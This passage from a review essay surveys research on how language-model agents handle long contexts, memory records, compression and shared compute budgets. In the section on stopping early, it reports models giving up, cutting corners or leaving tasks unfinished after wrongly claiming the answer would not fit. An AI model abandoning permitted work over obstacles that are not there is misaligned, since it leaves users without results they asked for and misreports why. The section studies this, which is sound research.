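A long log could be hard for a model because of its length, its many similar events, or repeated changes to the permission in question. Guo and Guo varied these three factors separately, always keeping the events that determined the right answer in the context window. They compared pairs of logs, one where refusal was right and one where it was wrong, and measured how often the model leaned more towards refusal in the first. A model that guessed would do so 50 per cent of the time.

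Raising the number of events about the permission in question from 3 to 17 changed this figure by less than 2 points. Including five times as many events about other permissions lowered it by 7 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 13 for the 7B version. Making the log four times longer lowered it by 12 and 9 points, respectively. So most of the drop comes from text irrelevant to the answer.

The position of the deciding event in the log, whether near the start or the end, made no detectable difference to how well the models used it. Human working memory, by contrast, fades within seconds.

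Guo and Guo fitted a formula in which every line has a small chance of making the model lose track of the relevant permission. For Qwen2.5-14B, the chance that it keeps track is roughly

e^(−0.011 × access events − 0.003 × routine lines).

With 86 access events and 170 routine lines, this is 23 per cent. Removing all the routine lines would raise it to 39 per cent. The formula fits both Qwen models tested, but phi-4's ability to tell the twins apart levels off on long logs instead of continuing to fall.

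Removing irrelevant text made the models more accurate. Guo and Guo gave them only the lines that could affect the answer, about three per question. On logs of 256 events, Qwen2.5-14B then answered 78 per cent of questions correctly and phi-4 answered 89 per cent, compared with about half when they had the full log. Adding the full log to the state lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 85 to 67 per cent, even though the log was entirely accurate.

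Models can still answer incorrectly when the text is short. Given the selected lines from logs of 64 events, phi-4 was right only 61 per cent of the time. In another test, Qwen2.5-14B saw only the latest events about one permission, and the last event always determined the answer. The model was wrong 2 to 6 per cent of the time with two lines and 18 to 31 per cent with four.

### Losing entries with room to spare

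An agent could avoid rereading a long log by keeping its own record of the current state. Guo and Guo had Qwen2.5-14B read 16 events at a time, rewrite a ledger of up to 256 tokens after each batch, and keep nothing else. After 256 events, it was right 50 per cent of the time. The final ledgers averaged only 171 tokens, and 8 of 80 included the permission it was asked about.

The full state took about 500 tokens, so even a perfect ledger would have had to leave something out. But the same thing happened in a simpler version with only a few permissions, where the full state took about 83 tokens. The ledgers averaged 80 tokens, yet only 11 of the 80 ledgers mentioned the relevant permission. Accuracy was 51 per cent with the ledgers and 98 per cent with the correct state.

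When the same model read the log one line at a time and turned each event into a structured record of who did what, it got 35,743 of 35,744 lines completely right.

The model can parse a line using only the line itself, but to rewrite the ledger, it must also copy every entry that the latest 16 events don't mention. It was told to drop facts that newer ones had replaced, but it also dropped entries that only looked inactive. Some of those still mattered, such as a withdrawal by a high-ranking office, which blocks later grants from lower-ranking ones. Once the model drops an entry, the next rewrite can't copy it, as happens with repeated summaries.

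Lost entries are only part of the problem. Guo and Guo took over more and more of the model's record-keeping and got these results at 256 events.

| How the agent keeps its record | Qwen2.5-14B | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model rewrites a ledger from the raw log | 50% | 60% |
| The model rewrites a table from parsed events | 59% | 58% |
| The model writes new entries, and a program prevents deletions | 69% | 61% |
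| A program applies the rules to parsed events | 80% | 84% |

When the models rewrote the table themselves, the table still named the relevant permission in 51 to 65 per cent of cases, so more entries survived than in Qwen2.5-14B's ledgers. But many of the entries were wrong because the models misapplied the rules. Preventing deletions helped Qwen2.5-14B but made little difference for phi-4.

Compressing the context into a summary also rewrites the record, so it can lose entries in the same way. A larger context window delays the first rewrite and makes later ones rarer, but it doesn't make any rewrite more accurate.

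### Mistakes that stay in view

A larger window also keeps more of the model's own mistakes in context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned each word a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models tested without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

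Small errors add up over a long task, but the models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones with a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1. This is another case of length causing harm even when the model has everything it needs in view. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But all the models did worse as the number of errors in their history increased, and making them larger did not solve this problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong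 answers is likely to continue with another.

Earlier errors didn't cause new ones in reasoning models. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues think reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for success instead of continuing a pattern. Not being able to see their reasoning from earlier turns may also have helped. Telling non-reasoning models to write out their steps didn't stop old errors from causing new ones.

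Reasoning also lets a model do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning couldn't reliably add the numbers for more than six words at once. When models were allowed to reason, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

Asking models to check their earlier answers helped Google's Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner, and Qwen3 reasoning models made mistakes in the checks. Hiding old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, because the latest total contained everything it needed. Clearing a long session can likewise help an agent that has stopped making progress.

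It's unclear how much this matters outside the experiment. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs and estimated that past errors had led to similar new ones in roughly 20 per cent of failures on general-assistant tasks, 33 per cent in online shopping and 48 per cent in a simulated household. These estimates are probably too high, because an agent may repeat a mistake when whatever caused it the first time is still there. Researchers can rule out that explanation by planting errors in the history, but not by reading about failed runs.

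### Do language models have working memory?

In n-back, a common test of human working memory, people see a series of items and judge whether each matches the one *n* steps earlier. They have to remember the earlier items, but a language model can look back at them in its context. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, therefore tested whether models could hold something they had never written down.

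In one test, Huang and colleagues told each model to think of a number from one to ten, then inserted a reply in which the model confirmed that it had. They asked whether the number was one 200 times, restarting from that same point each time, and repeated this for each of the other numbers. If a model has chosen a number and answers honestly, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to 1. For most of the 17 models, the sum was close to zero because they almost always answered "no".

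A few models came close to 1, but answering "yes" at random a tenth of the time would give the same sum, so this doesn't show that they had chosen a number. The best OpenAI model, a version of GPT-4o, scored 1.085 with ten numbers but 2.18 with three and zero with 30, so its good score was probably a coincidence.

In another test, models had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had no object in mind. But when they named the object in every question, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 games. Most of its failures therefore need another explanation, such as trouble comparing objects consistently.

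The number test is better evidence that these models don't hold an unwritten choice the way a person does. An agent's decision may therefore not last unless the agent writes it down, and even then the harness may delete it. In the OdysseyArena experiments, for example, Gemini had to work out rules again because the harness had removed its earlier reasoning.

### Capacity and control

If we count text in the context as working memory, language models have plenty of it. It is less clear whether they can control how they use it. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of standard psychological tests.

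| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating digits in order | 99–100% correct with 50 digits | Typically manage 7 digits |
| Repeating digits backwards | 0–83% correct with 15 digits | Typically manage 5 digits |
| Responding to a middle letter when its neighbours call for another answer | 40–60% correct | 93–96% correct |
| Sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning | 12–52% correct | 77% correct |

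The models stored digits without trouble but often failed to reverse them. In the card test, they had to work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number. Given the same instructions as people, none of the text-only models without reasoning did better than picking a rule at random, which would be right about a third of the time.

Models kept using the previous rule, the mistake that premature commitment would produce, in at most 10 per cent of their answers, about as often as people do. They made other errors far more often, and some seemed to find the correct rule and then lose it. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is controlling attention and adapting to change, not memory capacity.

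Reasoning largely fixed the errors on the letter test. Llama 3.1 8B scored 47 per cent on the conflicting letters, while a version trained to reason scored 91 per cent. Reasoning helped less with the cards, where even the best reasoning model scored only 53 per cent.

Newer models do much better. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On text versions of the tests, the best models matched or exceeded the human range, even at card sorting. The comparison group had only 11 people, but the results suggest that poor rule-switching was a weakness of particular models, not of language models in general.

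Haznitrama and colleagues still found a difference between models and people in a test of searching boxes for hidden tokens, where the best strategy is to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so remembering was their main difficulty. The models always had their earlier moves in context, but several scored near zero on the hardest version when the boxes appeared as images. Adding a text description with no new information raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.

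Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to use the information they already have, whereas people struggle to remember it. The best models rarely misread the boxes and mostly erred by choosing ones they should have ruled out. Trouble reading the images may still explain part of the models' difficulty.

Automatic notes restating the position at every turn made no significant difference in this test, but Guo and Guo's models did much better when given the current state. One likely reason is that the notes were added to the full history, while the state replaced it.

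### What survives of the human models

Models of human memory that assume a fixed capacity describe an agent well when its harness cuts the history, but they imply that extra text does no harm as long as it fits in the context window. Guo and Guo's results contradict this. Models in which remembering more has drawbacks describe agents better, as long as those drawbacks include lower accuracy as well as the use of more tokens and time.

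By their formula, removing 50 access events from the 256-line log would raise Qwen2.5-14B's chance of keeping track of the relevant permission from 23 to 40 per cent. Removing them would be worthwhile even with a 40 per cent chance of deleting something the model needed. For a model with a longer operational horizon, each line would reduce the chance of keeping track by less, so the acceptable risk of deleting something needed would be smaller.

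The predictions about forgetting also hold when an agent loses text. It should still repeat itself more after a compression that removes the record of a failure. But extra text can make these models perform worse, so the prediction that extra room makes no difference once everything relevant fits is wrong for them. We should also expect some repeats even when everything relevant fits, because agents repeat calls that are still in their context.

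The Minesweeper model needs a different change, because it drops possibilities only when its memory overflows, whereas Qwen2.5-14B dropped entries from a ledger that had room for them. But Qwen2.5-14B lacked the Minesweeper model's penalty for forgetting. If it had considered what it was about to lose, it would have kept more of the quiet entries, since each takes about 20 tokens and the average ledger had 85 to spare.

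Ho and colleagues' maze experiments suggest that people plan with the obstacles that matter and leave out many of the others. This kind of selection helped the models in Guo and Guo's experiment, but they were bad at doing it themselves. They did well when somebody else had selected the relevant lines, but badly when they had to ignore the irrelevant ones on their own.

The human models are less informative about mistakes that cause more mistakes. The closest match is Howes and Payne's first maze model, in which choosing a wrong word made the model more likely to choose it again. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that some reasoning models avoid the problem by working out each answer from scratch.

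## What should a limited memory keep, and do agents keep it?

In the access-log experiments, models did much better when somebody else had picked out the relevant lines. To judge how well an agent picks for itself, we need a standard for what it should have kept. Rate-distortion theory, which Jakob and Gershman apply to human memory, provides one. The rate is the amount of memory a record takes up, and the distortion is the loss from relying on the record instead of the original. For a given amount of memory, the best record has the least distortion.

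What a limited memory should keep depends on how we measure loss. For a compressed photograph, loss might be the difference in colour between the copy and the original. For an agent, *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) measures loss by how much worse the agent does at its task. By that measure, a faithful summary of an hour's work can be worse than a one-line note if the note leads to better decisions.

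### Which histories can share a memory entry

In the example of the online shop that charges some customers twice, suppose the agent will have to choose between two repairs, and its history could have gone in one of three ways. The table gives the chance that each repair works.

| What happened | Add a transaction key to each request | Change how the database handles keys |
|---|---|---|
| A: A longer timeout didn't help, and the error message reported a missing key | 90% | 20% |
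| B: The server log showed pairs of requests a second apart, all without a key | 80% | 30% |
| C: A longer timeout didn't help, and the error message reported a repeated key | 10% | 90% |

If memory has only two entries, two of these histories have to share one. A and C read almost alike, so a summariser that groups similar texts would put them together. The agent then couldn't tell them apart and could choose the wrong repair. Adding a key after C would lower its chance of success by 80 percentage points, and changing the database after A would lower it by 70. A and B have few words in common, but storing them together wouldn't reduce the chance of success, because adding a key is the better repair after both.

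*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) states this as a general rule. For a given decision, let Δ(h, a) be how much worse action a is than the best action after history h. A group of histories can share an entry with a loss of at most ε if, and only if, there is a single action a with

Δ(h, a) ≤ ε for every history h in the group.

The three histories need to be checked together, because each pair might share an acceptable action even if no action is acceptable for all three. This rule determines which differences between records matter, whereas the keep-or-redo rule determines whether a single record is worth keeping.

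### When the agent doesn't know what it will need

The rule assumes a particular decision. If the agent later has to list the customers who need refunds, it may need the server log in B but not the error message in A, so merging the two would be a mistake.

An agent can need much more memory when it doesn't know the next question. Suppose it has read 100 unrelated facts of 10 bits each and will need exactly one of them. If it knows which one, it can store just that fact in 10 bits, but otherwise it needs 1,000 bits to be safe. Colaco and Lahjouji put the extra memory needed at the question's entropy, which is only 6.6 bits here, but the agent actually needs 990 extra bits.

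Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, prove a limit for cases like this one. With N facts of k bits each and a memory of B bits, an agent that can't recover what it has dropped is right with probability at most

B/(Nk) + 1/k.

With room for 100 bits, the agent in the example is therefore right at most 20 per cent of the time. An agent that stores the original facts elsewhere can always be right, as long as its context has room for the instruction, a pointer to each fact and the one fact it retrieves. So when future questions are hard to predict, a short record should include where to find the details as well as what they implied.

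### A memory that splits entries only when it must

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* also introduces DeMem, a memory system built on the sharing rule. DeMem has a fixed number of slots and estimates how well each action works after each history. It marks two histories as incompatible only when the estimates are precise enough to show that no action would be good enough for both. Finding the best grouping is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so DeMem uses a fast approximation.

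The main test was LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. With GPT-4.1-mini answering, DeMem scored 92.0 per cent, the next best memory system scored 90.6, and the model scored 76.3 when given the whole conversation. Only DeMem's lead over the model with the whole conversation is larger than the variation between runs. DeMem split an entry on only 4.6 per cent of occasions, and 85 per cent of those splits agreed with the reference annotations.

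Similarity was a poor guide to what to keep. With the same budget, retrieving text by its description found 66 per cent of the evidence the questions required, while DeMem found 83 per cent.

However, the mathematical guarantees assume that the system can try each action many times after the same history and see how well it worked. An agent during a long run usually encounters each history only once. For the conversations, DeMem used a simpler check for conflicting answers, so its results support the idea of organising memory around decisions more than they support the guarantees.

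### Six problems and one budget

The resource-rational objective penalizes the use of computation as well as memory, and it is easier to see whether a model uses computation well. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems at once from mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with a single budget for all six. The budget was 20 or 80 per cent of what the same model had used without a limit, measured in output tokens when the model had no tools and in computing actions when it did.

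Wang and colleagues also ran each problem alone at several budgets, and used the results to estimate which division of the shared budget would solve the most problems. Models solved fewer problems than this estimate in 71 of 72 comparisons. For example, with no tools and the tighter budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 2.3 of the six mathematics problems, compared with an estimated 3.9 under the best division. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because the best division was chosen using success rates from only five runs at each budget level, and so favours problems on which the model got lucky.

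A simpler baseline gives each problem a sixth of the budget. With no tools and the looser budget, Wang and colleagues report in one place that this equal split beat the model's own division for three of the six models, and in another that it did so for four. But they count a problem as solved if any trial run solved it within its share, which overstates how well the equal split does.

The order of the problems gives clearer evidence that models divided their output poorly. Wang and colleagues shuffled the problems, so the first was no more valuable than the last. Yet with no tools and the tighter budget, models used 21 to 53 per cent of their output on the first problem, and every model did worse on the sixth than on the first.

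In one run, DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions for six programming problems. It used all ten on one problem that Wang and colleagues had classed as easy, fixing one error after another, and solved none of the six. In separate runs, it had solved four of the other five problems with two actions each.

Annotators who read the runs found that five of the six models did substantial work on more than half of the problems, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed its strategy in response to new evidence and the remaining budget in more than half of its runs. With tools, GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 never substantially changed strategy. The result for GPT-5.5 may be misleading because, unlike Hy-3, it ran with its reasoning switched off, and the annotators counted only changes they could see in the text.

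Wang and colleagues made three models try every problem once before using a second action on any of them, which helped in some cases. Under the tighter budget, all three solved more programming problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.6 to 4.1 out of six. But Hy-3's score on abstract reasoning fell from 1.2 to 0.5. A first attempt at a program produces error messages and test results that help the agent decide where to use its remaining actions, while a quick look at an abstract puzzle may use up an action and reveal very little.

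### Looking ahead without using the result

A model can also spend computation on reasoning that barely affects its decision. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied language models playing a four-in-a-row board game. They used GPT-5 to convert the models' written reasoning into search trees, which show the sequences of moves and replies a model considered.

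They then tried to predict each move from its tree. A shallow predictor scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. A deep predictor used the whole tree and assumed that each side would choose its best reply. The shallow predictor did better for every model. When only one predictor was right, it was the shallow one 1,236 times and the deep one 512 times. Earlier research on people playing the same game had found the reverse.

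Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of the reasoning from three models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 per cent of turns, depending on the model, so the choices depended partly on that reasoning. Restoring only the passages about that move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent. Restoring the deeper passages as well reduced it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

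The test may miss some of the influence of deep search, because a passage about a move's immediate consequences could include a judgment the model reached by looking further ahead. The study also covers only one game and leaves out proprietary models whose full reasoning isn't public.

Ignoring deep search could be sensible, because a model's predictions about distant positions may be too unreliable to use, as Chen and colleagues suggest. But in that case, a resource-rational planner wouldn't write them out. They think people avoid this waste because thinking takes effort, whereas language models aren't under the same pressure. If the harness keeps the reasoning, the unused predictions also take up context.

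### Training an agent to compress by the space left

Developers can supply that pressure through training. In *ContextBudget*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that answer questions by searching. Before each search result arrives, the agent sees how much of its context budget is left and how long the result is, but not what the result contains. It then chooses whether to merge none, some or all of its history. The researchers rewarded correct answers, gave no reward to runs that exceeded the budget, and cut the budget from 8,000 tokens to 4,000 during training.

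The hardest test combined 32 questions into one task, scored out of 32. The table shows scores with a budget of 8,000 tokens.

| Agent | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with no compression | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Best of the other methods | 1.21 | 2.85 |
| Budget-aware compression, untrained | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Budget-aware compression, trained | 2.94 | 4.55 |

The untrained agents had the same information and choices as the trained ones but used them badly. On tasks with eight questions, the larger untrained model scored 2.08 when it had no control over its history and only 0.10 when it did. Even the trained version scored only 4.55 out of 32, or about one correct answer in seven.

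Training also taught the agent to compress more when it needed more space. The smaller model compressed its history 1.1 times per task when it had two questions to answer and 2.7 times when it had 32. MEM1, a rival method that also relies on training, compressed less often as the number of questions rose, falling from 1.9 times to 1.3. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the trained agent kept everything with 46 per cent of the budget left, merged its older notes with 31 per cent left, and merged everything with 29 per cent left. The agent still did worse when space was very short, and the smaller model's score on 32 questions fell to 2.06 at 4,000 tokens.

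### Do agents compress without being told to?

Some agents do, but when they compress their history depends heavily on their instructions. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, November 2026) tested four recent models in NVIDIA's harness. Each model had a tool for replacing any part of its history with a summary, and it could retrieve the original later. It could also see how full its context was, and was told to consider compressing only when usage reached 85 per cent.

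GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compressed their history in 42 to 53 per cent of tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 4 per cent. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56 per cent on questions about US government finances when it managed its own context and 21 per cent when the harness compressed the context automatically. The benefit shrank with larger budgets. Opus did worse managing its own context than with automatic compression, until the budget was large enough that the two methods scored about the same.

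Opus can compress, despite its low figure. When Devoto and colleagues removed the instruction about 85 per cent, it compressed regularly and very early. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, Opus typically started when the budget was only 16 per cent full, and Kimi's typical starting point fell from 84 per cent to 29. Starting early hurt some models at budgets of 128,000 tokens or more. Kimi and DeepSeek scored about eight points lower than with automatic compression, while GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss.

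Verma (2026), in *Active Context Compression*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 also needed prompting to compress its context. When it could choose, it compressed about twice per coding task and saved 6 per cent of tokens. When it was told to compress every 10 to 15 tool calls, and reminded if it didn't, it compressed six times and saved 23 per cent. It solved three of the five tasks, as many as an agent that never compressed. On one task, though, it used more than twice as many tokens because it had to find information it had discarded. Five tasks are too few to show how compression affects success.

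Agents struggle to decide what to keep partly because they can't see how much space each record takes up. Xu and colleagues asked four models to estimate the size of their own history, and the models' typical errors ranged from 43 to 84 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash solved 38 of 75 long tasks when the harness displayed the size and age of each block of history, and 28 when it didn't. With the display, it moved text into storage less often (69 times rather than 255) and retrieved it more often (105 times rather than 57).

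But information about size does little to help an agent that can't act on it. When Wu and colleagues showed the remaining budget to a search agent with no means of compression, its scores barely improved. Hiding the budget from their own trained agent made it clearly worse.

### Stopping early when space seems short

A model that estimates its context is nearly full may give up on a task instead of compressing the context. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI company Cognition had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that little space was left. Researchers call this "context anxiety", although the evidence is about what models write and do and doesn't show that they feel anxious.

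In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested six models on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 discs. The researchers judged all the puzzles solvable within the models' token limits. They separated failures in which the model gave up, saying the task was too long, from those in which it tried and got the answer wrong. Giving up accounted for 73 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66 per cent of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The effect is therefore real but varies greatly between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in Cognition's report, was among the least affected on this task.

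The models wrongly stated that the answer wouldn't fit. Declining to write it out could still be reasonable because of its length. A puzzle with 12 discs takes 4,095 moves, so at ten tokens per move the answer alone would run to about 41,000 tokens.

Models overestimated their token use by 24 per cent on average when they expressed this worry and underestimated it by 19 per cent when they didn't. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimates lead models to give up. But they asked for the estimates after each attempt, so the figures can't show whether the overestimate or the giving up came first. Training on correct solutions that showed no sign of the worry reduced it by more than half, which suggests that giving up is partly a habit.

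Newer models still have this problem. Devoto and colleagues gave four models a budget of 64,000 tokens and looked at what each did after its first warning that the context was nearly full. Opus 5.5 usually gave a final answer, while the other three usually compressed their history and carried on. Space was short, but Opus could have made more by compressing its history too. Its lower scores at small budgets suggest that it missed some correct answers by stopping, although in some cases it may already have had the information it needed.

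### A description or a target?

Resource rationality is a standard that most current agents have yet to meet. A resource-rational agent would change how it compresses when memory becomes scarcer or more expensive. In Devoto and colleagues' experiment, removing a single sentence from the agents' instructions also changed their behaviour a great deal, even though the cost of memory stayed the same.

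One could still defend early compression as rational by assuming a large enough penalty for using memory. Kimi's developers penalised overly long runs during training, so Kimi may have adapted well to a penalty that its users don't face. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, it read 41 per cent fewer tokens than under automatic compression and scored slightly higher, but early compression at larger budgets lowered its score. Whether reading fewer tokens justifies losing eight points depends on the user. As with people, a fair test sets the penalty before looking at the behaviour, then changes it and checks whether the agent adjusts in the right direction.

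Wu and colleagues' trained agents come closest to passing such a test, because they compressed more when they had more to remember. That result covers one kind of task and budgets of a few thousand tokens. It shows that training can bring an agent closer to the target, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training already does.

The distinction affects which predictions from human planning should carry over to agents. An agent can repeat a failed test after losing the record of it, whether or not it is resource-rational. Other predictions assume that the agent uses its memory well, such as that it will look again when its memory is unreliable, or keep notes on the failures it is most likely to repeat. These should hold mainly for agents trained under the constraints they later face.

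## Which memory aids reduce which errors?

Stored facts reduce repeated lookups, which is the clearest case of a memory aid reducing the error it is meant to prevent. Records of earlier attempts probably also prevent some redundant searching. The effects of other aids are harder to judge, because most studies measure whether the agent succeeds rather than whether it repeats dead ends or commits too early.

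| Aid | Error it should reduce | Direct sign that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of finished subgoals | Overlooking relevant text in a long history | Fewer actions that contradict text in view |
| Records of tried and untried branches | Repeated dead ends and forgotten alternatives | Fewer repeated searches, more planned branches explored |
| Stored facts about the environment | Repeated lookups | Fewer lookups of known facts |
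| Notes that state when a conclusion applies | Ruling out good options too early | More returns to an option when conditions change |
| Advice saved from earlier sessions | Making the same mistake in each session | Fewer such mistakes in later sessions |

### Summaries of finished subgoals

*HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) organises an agent's history by subgoal. An agent changing a tyre might first set the subgoal of getting the tools out of the boot. While it works on this, it sees every action and result. When it moves on, the harness replaces those steps with a summary, and the agent can retrieve the originals later.

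The study tested GPT-4 Turbo in five simulated environments with a limit of 30 steps. An agent that kept its full history had an average success rate of 21 per cent. An agent that used summaries reached 42 per cent, with runs that were 3.8 steps shorter on average and a context that was 35 per cent smaller. The gains were uneven. In a task that involved carrying objects between rooms, both agents succeeded half the time, although the summaries halved the context.

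The agent with the full history still had every record, so the summaries can't have helped by restoring missing ones. They may have helped by leaving less text to search through, but setting subgoals could also help by itself. Hu and colleagues separated these two effects on the tyre task.

| What the agent could see | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no subgoals | 10% | 28.4 |
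| Subgoals and full history | 40% | 22.8 |
| Subgoals and only the last result of each finished one | 30% | 24.2 |
| Subgoals and a summary of each finished one | 60% | 19.0 |

Setting subgoals accounts for 30 of the 50 points, and the summaries account for the other 20. Every success rate here is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten tasks, so those 20 points may come from only two tasks. Keeping only the last result of each subgoal also shortened the history but did no better than keeping everything, so the content of the summary seems to matter.

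Hu and colleagues didn't count repeated actions, so the nearest measure is the share of actions that the environment could carry out. In a block-stacking task, this share fell below 10 per cent after step 20 for agents with the full history, but stayed above 80 per cent for agents with summaries. Some invalid actions are repeats. One agent with its full history tried three times in a row to loosen a nut without a wrench, and got the same error each time. But an agent can also make many different invalid moves, so this measure can't show how much repetition the summaries prevented.

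### Records of tried and untried branches

An agent that forgets its alternatives may never return to them. In *RE-TRAC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to check for this in failed runs of agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. It identified a branch that the agent had planned to explore but never did in 83 to 93 per cent of these runs, depending on the agent's model. Forgotten branches may not be why the runs failed, though, because agents that find the answer early also leave branches unexplored, and the figures don't cover successful runs.

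RE-TRAC has the agent attempt the same question eight times. After each attempt, the agent writes a summary of its conclusions, evidence and sources, failed attempts and unexplored branches. The next attempt starts from that summary. The table gives the percentage of 300 questions answered correctly. In the middle column, the model made eight attempts with no shared memory, and a vote weighted by its stated confidence picked the answer.

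| Model | One attempt | Eight separate attempts | Eight attempts with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 25.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| o3 | 54.9 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 64.7 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.3 | 57.0 | 60.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 37.7 | 48.0 | 60.7 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from making more attempts. For the first four models, the summaries added between 0.1 and 3.8 points, which could be chance. GLM-4.7 gained much more, but it was poor at choosing among its own answers. The summaries may have helped it combine evidence from several attempts, whether or not it had been repeating failures.

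The savings are better evidence that the agent did less redundant work. With o3, attempts that shared summaries used about half as many tokens and tool calls as separate attempts and were just as accurate. We would expect this if the agent stopped repeating searches, but it could also happen if the agent trusted an earlier answer and stopped sooner. Zhu and colleagues didn't count repeated searches.

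The summaries could also hold an agent back. In early tests, agents relied on them too much and kept following the same line of search. Zhu and colleagues then told the agents to judge whether the summary was useful and to explore more widely. After eight attempts, o3 scored 71.7 per cent with this instruction and 68.9 per cent without it. That 2.8-point gap is small, given that o3 scored 69.8 per cent in the main comparison with what appears to be the same set-up.

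A cleaner test changes only which model writes the summaries. A 4-billion-parameter search agent answered 30.0 per cent of questions correctly with its own summaries and 38.5 per cent with summaries from the much larger GLM-4.7. A 30-billion-parameter agent gained nothing from the change. Summary quality therefore matters for the small agent, although GLM-4.7 may also have contributed reasoning that the agent hadn't done.

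In *ReTRACE*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar record for chemistry. Their agent plans how to make a molecule by working backwards to ingredients chemists can buy. It saves complete routes with their scores, and before abandoning a branch it records the reason and the branch's weakest score. The harness shows the agent this record as planning continues and rejects trivial variants of saved routes.

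In one run, the agent saved a route that scored 0.80, then reordered the steps and got 0.74 and 0.62. It concluded that the order wasn't the problem, tried two other ways of building the molecule, and ended with a route that scored 0.83. This is how an agent should use such a record, but a single run isn't enough to show that the agent needed the record.

The overall results can't show this either. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the top-ranked route passed an automated chemical audit for 97.9 per cent of 190 molecules. To test parts of the harness, Xie and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and removed one group of features at a time: the tools that suggest reactions, the route scores and the tools for analysing molecules. Removing the route scores, for example, lowered the pass rate from 70.0 to 52.1 per cent. They never removed the record of routes and abandoned branches, so its contribution is unknown.

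They did count repeated tool calls when they trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to use the same harness. Each run had at most 40 rounds and a context window of about 131,000 tokens.

| Model | Molecules with an approved route, out of 40 | Exact repeated calls per molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11 | 10.5 |
| After the main training method | 23 | 9.7 |
| After an alternative training method | 9 | 9.3 |

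Success more than doubled while repetition hardly changed, and the model with the least repetition had the fewest approved routes. Some of the repeats may have been useful, because the count includes identical calls whatever they returned. Even so, a researcher who saw only the rise in success could easily have credited it to fewer repeated failed calls.

### Facts and advice from earlier attempts

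Stored facts are the only memory aid for which researchers have directly measured the error they are meant to reduce. In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, Li and Tao (2026) gave agents five attempts at each question without telling them whether an answer was right. After each attempt, a stronger model wrote notes for the next one. Some notes were facts about the environment, such as the names of a database's tables, and others were advice about strategy. The table shows results for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 51 database questions, where a question counts as solved if any of the five attempts was correct.

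| Notes from earlier attempts | Questions solved | Average steps per attempt | Later attempts that skipped listing the tables | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 6.1 | 4% | $2.20 |
| Facts | 47.1% | 4.9 | 77% | $2.66 |
| Advice | 58.8% | 6.4 | 5% | $5.02 |
| Both | 52.9% | 5.9 | 20% | $5.89 |

Without notes, the agent listed the database's tables again in nearly every attempt. With facts extracted by the stronger model, it did so in only about a quarter of later attempts. This shortened its runs but didn't help it solve more questions, presumably because listing the tables again wastes a step without leading to a wrong answer. Extracting the facts raised the total cost.

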